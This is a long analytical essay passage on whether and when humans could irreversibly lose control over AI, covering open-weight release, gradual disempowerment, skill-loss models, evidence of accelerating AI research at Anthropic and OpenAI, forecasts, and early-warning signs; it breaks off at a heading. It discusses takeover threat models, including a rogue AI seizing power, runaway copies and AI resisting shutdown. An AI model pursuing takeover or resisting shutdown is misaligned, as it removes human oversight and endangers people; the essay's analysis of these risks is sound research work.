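A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but not one whose files it has published, because anyone may have kept a copy. Meta has published the files of its Llama models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has also published model files. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) gives the choice between open and closed release as an example of an early decision that shapes what can happen later.

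Publishing a model is irreversible in a strict sense, since nobody can prove that every copy is gone. But a model does nothing until someone runs it, and running a large one takes expensive chips, so controlling the chips could limit the harm for a while. If hardware keeps improving by a factor of about 1.5 a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same model will be seven to eight times cheaper to run after five years. Many people might then be able to run a model that few could use when it was released.

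### Losing control gradually

Control may be lost without a single disastrous system. Kasirzadeh contrasts the "decisive" hypothesis, in which an abrupt event destroys humanity or its prospects, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms build up and weaken society until another shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, networks of hacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and people censor themselves because someone might be watching. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with. For example, a government that nobody trusts will struggle to organize a response to a cyberattack.

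This is a plausible account of how a society becomes fragile, but it explains less well why the change would be permanent. A collapse severe enough to end modern civilisation would probably also shut down the data centres and chip factories that AI needs. If people survived, they might rebuild, and Price's exception about a calamity allows for that. The scenario needs another reason why recovery would fail, such as a pandemic that killed nearly everyone.

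*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how the change could become irreversible slowly, without a collapse. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because those systems can't function without people. In the United States, about 60% of economic output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70%. Governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders.

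If AI did this work better and more cheaply, people would lose that influence without anyone trying to take it. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because their governments depend less on taxing citizens and can often ignore them. With AI, people might still hold elections and see their welfare improve while their influence shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until many people can't meet their basic needs.

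Competition would make the process hard to stop. A company that kept people in charge of every important decision would be slower than its rivals, and a country that did so might fall behind in defence and trade. Kulveit and colleagues argue that those who resist the pressure would eventually lose out to those who don't. Everyone might prefer more human control and still be unable to restore it alone without falling behind.

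Attempts at repair could make things worse. Suppose a government taxed AI companies and paid an income to everyone who had lost their job. This would solve the immediate problem, but citizens would come to depend on the state for their living as the state stopped depending on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. It illustrates the self-reinforcement that a lasting change requires, but they don't estimate how strong it would be, and a government that people could still vote out would have reason to keep paying them.

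### What happens when people stop practising

Even if everyone agreed to go back, they might have forgotten how to do the work. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model this with two quantities that run from 0 to 1. H is human capability, and D is the share of work that people delegate to AI. Capability changes according to:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part represents learning, which requires both practice and some existing skill. A small number, ε, allows for teaching people from scratch. The second part represents forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. If α and β are equal, a population that has half its full skill and delegates half its work forgets about twice as fast as it learns. In a second equation, delegation grows when AI's capability, K, is above H, and grows faster when other people also delegate.

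Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 time steps. Average human capability ended above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but at 0.59 when K was 0.85, 0.16 when K was 0.90, and less than 0.05 when K was 0.95. The drop was steepest at a K of about 0.85. They call this a paradox because a modest improvement in the tool leaves its users much less capable. By their measure, which is based on test scores, GPT-4 had reached 0.86 in March 2023, though they warn that such scores may overstate how well AI does real work.

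With K at 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of their tasks without AI raised their final capability from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues correctly describe this as 92% more capability, but people had still lost most of their skill. Raising it above 0.5, the level they treat as resilient, required people to do 40% of their tasks without AI. Unreliable AI also helped, as capability ended at 0.346 when AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, compared with 0.127 when it never failed.

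There is good evidence that people lose skills they don't use. In one experiment that Park and colleagues cite, students who practised with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower in exams without it than students who never had access. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed the effect. In another study, after 19 experienced endoscopists had worked with AI for 12 weeks, their rate of finding precancerous growths without it was 21% lower than before.

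The evidence for a threshold is much weaker. Park and colleagues used each of these studies to set a forgetting rate, so the studies can't also test the model. They also fit 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries closely with only three adjustable numbers, but they used internet adoption as the measure of delegation and left out the equation for how delegation grows. The threshold comes from the two equations together, so the close fit is little evidence for it. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis.

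They also overstate how permanent the loss would be when they write that a society that delegated for ten years would need centuries of practice to recover. In their equation, if people stopped using AI completely, capability would rise from zero to one half in about 92 time steps, less than half the length of a simulation. The paper gives 2,000 steps for this recovery, and elsewhere a recovery time of about 78. Dividing 1 by the initial speed of recovery gives 2,000, but this ignores that learning gets faster as skill returns.

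In this model, people stay trapped mainly because they keep delegating. Park and colleagues compare them to a bacterium that lives inside aphids and has lost about 87% of its ancestral genes because its host provides what it needs. Unlike the bacterium, people can leave textbooks and recordings to help others relearn what was lost. Some skills are hard to learn from a book, though, and a country whose surgeons had forgotten how to operate would have a terrible few years while new ones trained.

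Institutions can lose abilities too. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes governments that repeatedly move money and experts from prevention to the latest crisis. Eventually they have nobody left who could challenge an AI system's decisions, and rebuilding that expertise would mean taking resources away from more urgent work. In Sahoo's simulations, institutions pass the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as formal ways to contest decisions. The model assumes a level of expertise below which recovery becomes infeasible, so these time spans are not forecasts.

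### Power that stays with its owners

People could also lose control to other people who have better machines. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call one version of this the "dominance doctrine". According to its supporters, the first country or company to automate AI research could turn a small lead into an insurmountable one. It could then develop weapons that disable its opponents' defences and use them to shut down every rival AI programme.

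In this scenario some people still control the machines, but everyone else can no longer correct or replace these rulers. Past dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, the army changed sides or crowds refused to go home. AI could make the last two less effective. Automated police and soldiers wouldn't refuse orders out of sympathy for protesters, and surveillance might identify the organizers before a protest began. Rulers would still die, but machines might keep enforcing their instructions no matter who succeeded them.

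The doctrine assumes that the lead will keep growing, that it will produce decisive weapons, and that the winner will keep control of its own AI, all of which are uncertain. Amadori and colleagues add that a country that won the race might become unstable internally, because its leaders could fight over who commands the machines. But if one group won that struggle, it would have a strong reason to ensure that nobody could challenge it again, which makes this one of the stronger cases for lasting change.

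### What people could still undo

Turning AI systems off would undo the change if they didn't resist and people could do without them. Shutdown is less useful once hospitals, banks and water companies rely on AI, because it could kill people. Companies can reduce that danger by keeping staff who know how to run things by hand. This also preserves skills that people might otherwise lose, but it costs money every year, and competitors that don't keep such staff will have lower prices.

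Machines also depend on people for electricity, cooling and new chips. A rogue AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its power supply, because nobody would repair the grid or bring fuel to the power stations. This dependence is probably the best reason to think a sudden takeover could still fail or remain reversible, and it also limits what runaway copies can do. The protection lasts only until robots can do the mining, manufacturing and repairs. It also doesn't prevent gradual disempowerment, since people would willingly keep powering machines they relied on.

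Many competing AI systems might prevent any one of them, or its owners, from taking over, much as LeCun expected a specialised machine to beat a rogue one. This would address the fear that one country or company could lock in its power, provided that the rivals stay roughly equal and don't cooperate against people. But the more rivals there are, the harder it is for any of them to slow down.

Jedlička objects that people in the gradual scenarios hardly fight back. In his view, Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, counts the feedback that strengthens AI's hold but not the feedback that could weaken it. He points to strikes by Hollywood writers, hunger strikes against AI development and attempts to sabotage training data. People who lose professional jobs may also be better placed to organize than earlier workers who lost theirs to machines. Park and colleagues' model has a similar gap,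 because social pressure in it only pushes people to delegate more.

The criticism of Kasirzadeh goes slightly too far, since her diagram of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries. Jedlička's historical examples are also mixed. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, but mechanisation continued, and he acknowledges that the direct effects were often short-lived. Resistance shows that a slide towards machine control need not be smooth, but it doesn't show that people would win. Some people might even resist turning the machines off. Jedlička expects AI to become part of family life and care, and anyone who loved an AI companion might fight to keep it on.

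His point about uneven adoption is stronger. Europe, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so they are unlikely to hand over the same decisions at the same time. Places that moved slowly could see what went wrong elsewhere, and their workers would still have skills that others had lost. This is a good answer to concerns about lost skills and harms that build up over decades, but uneven adoption offers little protection against a single attempt that goes wrong in one laboratory, or against rivals powerful enough to force slower countries to follow.

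Political institutions have recovered from terrible failures before. South Korea and Taiwan moved from dictatorship to democracy, and Kulveit and colleagues give part of the credit to governments' need for educated workers. These recoveries offer some reassurance, but if recovery depends on rulers needing their people, they are a poor guide to a world where rulers don't need them. Institutions are most likely to correct a mistake while citizens still have jobs and can strike, and soldiers can still refuse orders, and some lawmakers want to preserve the option of stopping AI by law before they lose that power.

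Competition is hard to escape alone, but a rule that binds everyone can end it. Jedlička describes how an Act of Parliament settled Britain's conflict over the width of railway tracks in 1846. In the United States, a single standard replaced more than twenty incompatible widths after the Civil War. In 1886, crews in the South changed the width of thousands of miles of track in about two days. People could therefore reverse an established technical choice once enough of them agreed. But each railway gained by using the same width as its neighbours, whereas under an agreement to shut down AI, a country would gain by secretly keeping its own running.

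## How near is the threshold?

The time left to reach such an agreement depends on which threshold it has to come before. Self-amplification looks nearest, because AI was already speeding up AI research in 2026, although nobody has shown that the gains compound. Machines that match people at everything are probably further away, unless AI research produces them quickly. Nobody has a measurement that would show when humans would lose control.

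### From two centuries to a few years

Price predicted that intelligence would escape from biology by 2200. By late 2026, people who follow AI closely were arguing about whether superintelligence would arrive the following year. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months. He expects this to compress so much progress into a single year that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

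Two weeks later Patel hosted a debate between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, still 160 years before the end of Price's window.

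These forecasts are about different events. Patel's first prediction is about AI research, so it concerns self-amplification, while his second is about AI at human level and beyond. Erdil's 20% is for an explosion that goes past human experts within about two years, so he could without contradiction expect weaker self-amplification much sooner than 2040.

The forecasts are also less independent than they look. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects predictions that people revised after a single METR report on Anthropic, so if that report is wrong, many of those predictions are wrong too.

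### How much AI research does AI do?

Chan and colleagues cite two figures from Anthropic. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

The second figure is more informative, because an engineer could plan every detail of a program and have AI type it out. AI would then have written 100% of the code, but the engineer would have done most of the thinking. Work done under light supervision is closer to what a self-amplifying loop needs, though at 26%, people or more closely supervised AI still do nearly three-quarters of the work.

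*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's data to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. A straight line through the two figures reaches 100% in about November 2027, but a standard S-shaped curve through the same points passes 50% in October 2026 and 90% in January 2027. Both projections would be too early if the last tasks to automate are the hardest, which seems likely. Chan and colleagues note, for example, that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. They also cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

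It is also unclear how much faster all this makes researchers. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents' median estimates were that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3. The gain in value is plausibly smaller because people who can do a task faster often spend the time saved on less important extras.

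### Anthropic's doubled pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of acceleration. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

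The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer brought the estimate down to 1.4. The gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

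METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of twice that pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders mostly can't check the 80% estimate. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

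*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through both better methods and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Cotra uses 2 to 3 because some of the speed-up may have other causes. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so her final estimate is about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

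This is far above the figures in METR's survey, though the survey is older and Anthropic's staff use stronger internal models. Cotra's calculation also depends heavily on how well labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. If labour is a poor substitute, as one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates implied, even unlimited labour might not double the pace. In that case, AI must also be getting more out of each experiment, or something else must be causing part of the acceleration.

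### Faster is not the same as self-amplifying

A doubled pace doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the self-amplification threshold. A single large boost from AI in late 2025 could also have doubled it for a while, before progress drifted back towards its old pace. Compounding gains would keep raising the pace, perhaps to three or four times the old one. Only one year of data is available, and the two cases could look the same in the first year.

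Cotra's extrapolation, which she calls naive, assumes that the gains compound and predicts superintelligence within a year. Chan and colleagues wrote in September that productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but gains from newer systems were probably approaching it. This fits the estimates of r, most of which are slightly above 1 with ranges that extend below it.

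AI progress has also accelerated before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new technique like this can raise the pace for a year or two without any feedback.

### OpenAI's loss curve

Another sign of acceleration comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal record of how well its models do this. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Researchers usually track the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, where lower is better.

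OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the loss is in natural logarithms, perplexity had been falling by about 2% a year and then began to fall by about 14% a year.

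An anonymous LessWrong user, gw (2026), offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company may have fixed the problem and then caught up by using known improvements and computers it already had. This explanation fits the timing well, and it would mean that the steep part of the curve can't last. The measurement may also be flawed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a flaw and that OpenAI concedes its sample of code is small.

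Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although they came out almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 is far more capable. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss data departed from their earlier trend in 2026, but two broader indexes of capability did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. The loss curve is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence that AI caused the improvement.

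### Choosing what to work on

Research also requires judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, and AI is much weaker at this than at programming. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

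With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% 19 times out of 20. The August result was therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and the lower scores in November don't show that models got worse. But they suggest that a year of rapid progress in other areas did little for this ability.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measure of the length of task that AI can complete, adding longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

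Chan and colleagues, however, cite studies in which AI predicted better than human experts which research ideas would work and which next step was worth taking. Experiments can show whether an idea works, whereas TASTE measures agreement with experts about proposals nobody has tried. AI may therefore be learning to judge research where results are easy to score, but lagging where people have to rely on experience.

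The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman draws a stronger conclusion in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He argues that great scientific advances come from new concepts, and that no training score could have led a machine from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He compares AI's self-improvement to attempts to create life from simple chemicals. Chemists can make many of the components but can't get them to sustain one another, and he argues that programs that improve their own code likewise don't add up to a self-sustaining process. He expects the major improvements in AI that require new ideas to come from people for the foreseeable future.

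This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon do research entirely without people, but self-amplification doesn't require that. Progress might also come mostly from many small improvements, which can be measured. Poor judgement would prevent self-amplification only if people couldn't review ideas quickly enough, or if AI wasted too much scarce compute on bad ones.

### Doing paid work

The human-level threshold covers the whole range of intellectual tasks, so we can infer little about it directly from evidence about AI research. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is more useful because it uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An AI system passes a project if reviewers judge its work at least as good as a human professional's. At first, the best system passed 2.5% of projects. In November 2026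 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

This is a remarkable rise for thirteen months, and it is unlikely to reflect only skill at exam questions. But Fable 5.2 still fell short on nearly three-fifths of the projects, and customers would have to check every project unless they could tell in advance which ones would fall short. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to clients or cooperating with a team, which takes up much of the day in most office jobs.

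AI systems with high scores don't always make people more productive either. Chan and colleagues cite a study by Whitfill and others, which found that many AI-written code changes passed a standard benchmark's tests but were not good enough for the real project. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) thinks developers are probably faster with AI now, but its follow-up data are only very weak evidence of how much faster. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

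People may overestimate how much AI helps them. Respondents to METR's survey estimated in retrospect that the value of their work with AI was 1.3 times normal in March 2025, around the time when the developers in the experiment were slower with AI. The two groups did different work, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason to treat reports of tenfold gains with caution.

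Even Patel (2026) does not think current models are close to replacing office workers. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he says that their lack of basic learning abilities makes them less productive. He expects AI to master AI research first and then use it to overcome these weaknesses. If this self-amplification turned out to be weak, he would have much less reason to expect human-level AI by 2030.

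### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case against any kind of threshold. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can remain in control of and whose effects will unfold over decades. They still consider it important, and compare it to electricity and the internet.

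They separate the invention of new methods from the development of products and from the adoption of those products. Each step has its own speed limit. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because the motors saved little until owners redesigned their buildings and reorganized the work. AI faces similar delays, and longer ones where mistakes can kill people. American hospitals used a program that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, until outside researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases. The developer's tests had shown much better results. Experiences like this make hospitals careful, and even improved AI must still be tested on patients.

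Headline figures on AI use can also mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it helped with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

They also doubt that intelligence confers as much power as Price assumed. In their view, people using ordinary tools can already do some important tasks, such as predicting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests, nearly as well as they can be done. Much of a future machine's apparent advantage in intelligence would be an advantage in power, and people decide how much power to give it. They therefore think it more useful to restrict what AI systems may do than to predict how clever those systems will become.

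In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified the limits of this argument in a joint statement with Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect rapid change. Both sides agreed that AI would probably pass most existing benchmarks soon but might still fail at everyday tasks. They also agreed that a much stronger form of AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future, so they now disagree largely about whether that will happen. Kapoor's position seems to have changed little in 2026. He told MIT Technology Review in November that he wasn't surprised by the models' poor results on METR's open-ended tasks.

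The argument from slow adoption is persuasive for hospitals, courts and factories, but least persuasive for AI companies, which develop the technology and can use it themselves without anyone's permission. Anthropic's code went from almost entirely human-written to mostly AI-written in sixteen months, while adoption of the electric motor took forty years. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the wider economy, self-amplification could begin inside a few companies while most workplaces have barely changed.

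### Surveys and failed forecasts

AI researchers as a group have expected slower progress than the forecasters of late 2026. In the largest survey, from late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. Both surveys predate nearly all the evidence above, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

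The answers also depended heavily on the wording. When the survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date moved from 2047 to 2116. A machine that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the two dates should be about the same. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and that neither date deserves much weight.

Confident forecasts have a poor record. In 1965, the year of Good's paper, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Sceptical forecasts have failed recently too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. In October, Klainerman called it irresponsible of the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to predict that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within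 a few years. Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis the following month. Klainerman can still reply that Tsimerman also predicted insightful new definitions, which are harder to judge than proofs.

Simon's failed forecast shows the risk of assuming that success on some tasks will soon extend to all of them. Recent failed forecasts mostly concern tasks where results are easy to check, and on these sceptics have repeatedly expected too little. This record favours early dates for programming and mathematics, and a wider range of dates for AI that can do everything people do. Erdil's predictions for 2027 follow this pattern. He expects robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI that can beat any game on Steam, an online store for computer games.

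### Losing control

None of these measures tracks whether people could still correct, stop or replace the AI systems they depend on. Paul Christiano comes closest to giving a date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view that, without a slowdown, there is a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. This is a forecast of what AI could do. For people to lose control in this way, the system would also have to try to take over, and succeed while it still needed people to supply its electricity and chips. The chance of losing control suddenly within a year should therefore be lower than the chance of building such a system, though Christiano considers a takeover within that time a serious risk.

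The growth in lightly supervised AI work at Anthropic is more relevant to gradual loss of control than any benchmark. When AI did 1% of the work with light supervision, people could fairly easily have gone back to doing it themselves. At 26% they probably still could, though more slowly. If the share approached 100%, fewer people would understand the systems well enough to notice a fault or take over the work. No comparable figures exist for governments, banks or armies, where losing that ability would matter more.

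## Could anyone recognise the threshold before crossing it?

In the University of Cambridge's 2012 announcement, Price said that AGI might bring a "Pandora's box" moment that, "if missed, could be disastrous". He didn't think anyone could predict it with certainty, and he saw that as a reason to do more research. Whether anyone could recognise the moment depends on which threshold he meant. A company could probably detect self-amplification soon after it began if it measured the right things, though outsiders couldn't easily check. There may be no single moment when AI reaches human level. People might not discover that they had lost control of AI until they tried to exercise that control.

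People can fail to recognise the threshold because the concept is too vague to specify a definite moment, because nobody has measured the quantity that matters, or because the evidence arrives too late. Better data would help with the last two problems but not the first.

### Is there a moment to recognise?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, that no recognisable moment will mark AGI's arrival. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Anyone who watched the first test could tell without a definition whether the bomb had worked, and the bomb changed world politics almost immediately. They expect AGI's arrival to be unobservable and to have no immediate effect.

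Part of their case is that every kind of definition of AGI fails. In 2018 OpenAI defined it by its effects, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". But those effects depend on what people allow AI to do. An AI system can't replace a medical researcher if nobody lets it run large experiments on patients, however capable it is. Other definitions require human-like understanding, which researchers don't know how to observe. Most definitions rely on test scores, which developers can raise without making their systems much more useful.

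Older tests don't help either. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* cites the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that machines would soon grease cars and play office politics. A later "coffee test" requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's home. A language model without a robot body would fail both, even if it could prove the Riemann hypothesis. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw only a marginal improvement.

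But people can cross a boundary even if it is blurred. Nobody can name the minute when evening becomes night, yet it is dark at midnight. Many traffic laws require headlights from half an hour after sunset, which is arbitrary but easy to check. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that we would learn little from a company's announcement of AGI, but the world could still be very different once the boundary is crossed.

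AI's uneven abilities are a more practical problem. One reader of Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) imagined that full human ability requires three traits, which AI acquires one at a time. By the time a machine reached human level in the third, it would probably be far beyond people in the other two. Anyone waiting for AI to match people at everything would therefore still be waiting after many of the important changes had happened. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted in Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), thinks AI may already have dangerous capabilities, so he wants scientists to test for specific risks.

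Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that there is a critical point after which people can't stay in control, since people decide how much power AI gets. This is a claim about how people will behave, and vagueness doesn't support it. They think self-improvement, however, could produce some sudden changes, and they want early-warning systems for it. They also point out that AGI might exist long before self-improvement or long after it.

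### What a rising curve can't show

Self-amplification has a sharp definition, a reproduction number above 1, but that number is hard to measure. A benchmark curve shows how fast models are improving, but a company could produce the same curve by hiring more people, buying more computers or getting more help from AI. Burtsev adds that a company could be past the threshold before its progress looked unusual. So we can't tell from the steepness of the curve whether progress is feeding on itself.

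He proposes measuring capability by how cheaply AI can do a fixed set of research tasks, to a fixed standard and at fixed prices. Researchers would then have to estimate the recursive gain, the transmitted share and the hardening for several generations of models. A company could estimate the gain by giving some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then comparing the teams' contributions to the next system. As far as outsiders know, no company has done this.

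Chan and colleagues also want simpler indicators, such as the fraction of research contributions that come from AI and how quickly algorithms become more efficient. To estimate the returns to research effort, they would need to know how companies divide their spending among people, experiments and AI systems that do research. Companies hold most of this information, and they use new models internally before anyone else sees them.

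Even good measurements could leave the question unanswered. Suppose a company estimates its reproduction number at 1.08, but its figures for the transmitted gain and the growing difficulty could each be off by 20% in either direction. The true number could be anywhere from 0.72 to 1.62.

A company would lose very little by overlooking the exact moment of crossing if the reproduction number stayed just above 1. At 1.02, with a six-month delay before improvements can help with research, a small lead would take at least 17 years to double. The company would be in much more trouble if the number kept climbing and the measurements arrived a year late.

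### Warnings from lakes and ice cores

Ecologists and climate scientists can sometimes get a warning before a tipping point, because a system approaching one tends to recover more slowly from small disturbances. They call this critical slowing down.

The equation for hysteresis, dx/dt = h + x − x³, shows why a system recovers more slowly as it nears a threshold. Near a resting point x, a small disturbance shrinks at the rate 3x² − 1. When the outside pressure h is 0, the lower resting point is −1 and the rate is 2. As h rises towards the threshold at 0.385, the resting point moves towards −0.577 and the rate falls towards zero, so the system hardly recovers.

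Scientists look at the climate's natural fluctuations because nobody can push the climate and time its recovery. The slower the recovery, the more each measurement resembles the previous one and the larger the fluctuations become. The table gives approximate values for this equation, assuming small random disturbances of constant strength and one measurement per unit of time.

| Pressure h | Recovery rate | Correlation between successive measurements | Variance compared with h = 0 |
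|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 2.3 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 10.5 |

The method has worked on a real lake. In an experiment reported in 2011, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to one lake over three years and left a neighbouring lake alone. The warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing. In a later experiment, Michael Pace and colleagues fertilised the same lake until they saw signs of an algal bloom, then stopped, and the bloom subsided. Vasilis Dakos and colleagues found in 2008 that eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past had all followed a period of slowing down.

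Such warnings don't always appear. Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen found none in Greenland ice cores before the abrupt warmings of the last ice age. They concluded that random shocks had probably pushed the climate from one state to another. A canoe can capsize in the same way when one big wave hits it on an otherwise calm day.

AI lacks most of what made the lake experiments work. The lake had a normal state to return to, whereas AI capabilities keep rising. The ecologists changed the lake slowly, measured it constantly and compared it with a second lake, but there is no second world to compare with ours. One new training method could also have the same effect as the big wave. Unlike a lake, an AI company could react to a warning. It might slow down, or it might speed up to stay ahead of its rivals and keep the data to itself.

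Burtsev's model implies a version of critical slowing down. Below the threshold, the effects of a one-off improvement fade, and they fade more slowly as the reproduction number approaches 1. A company could in principle track how long each improvement's benefit lasts, but each observation would take months, and the reproduction number could pass 1 between two observations.

### Smoke under the door

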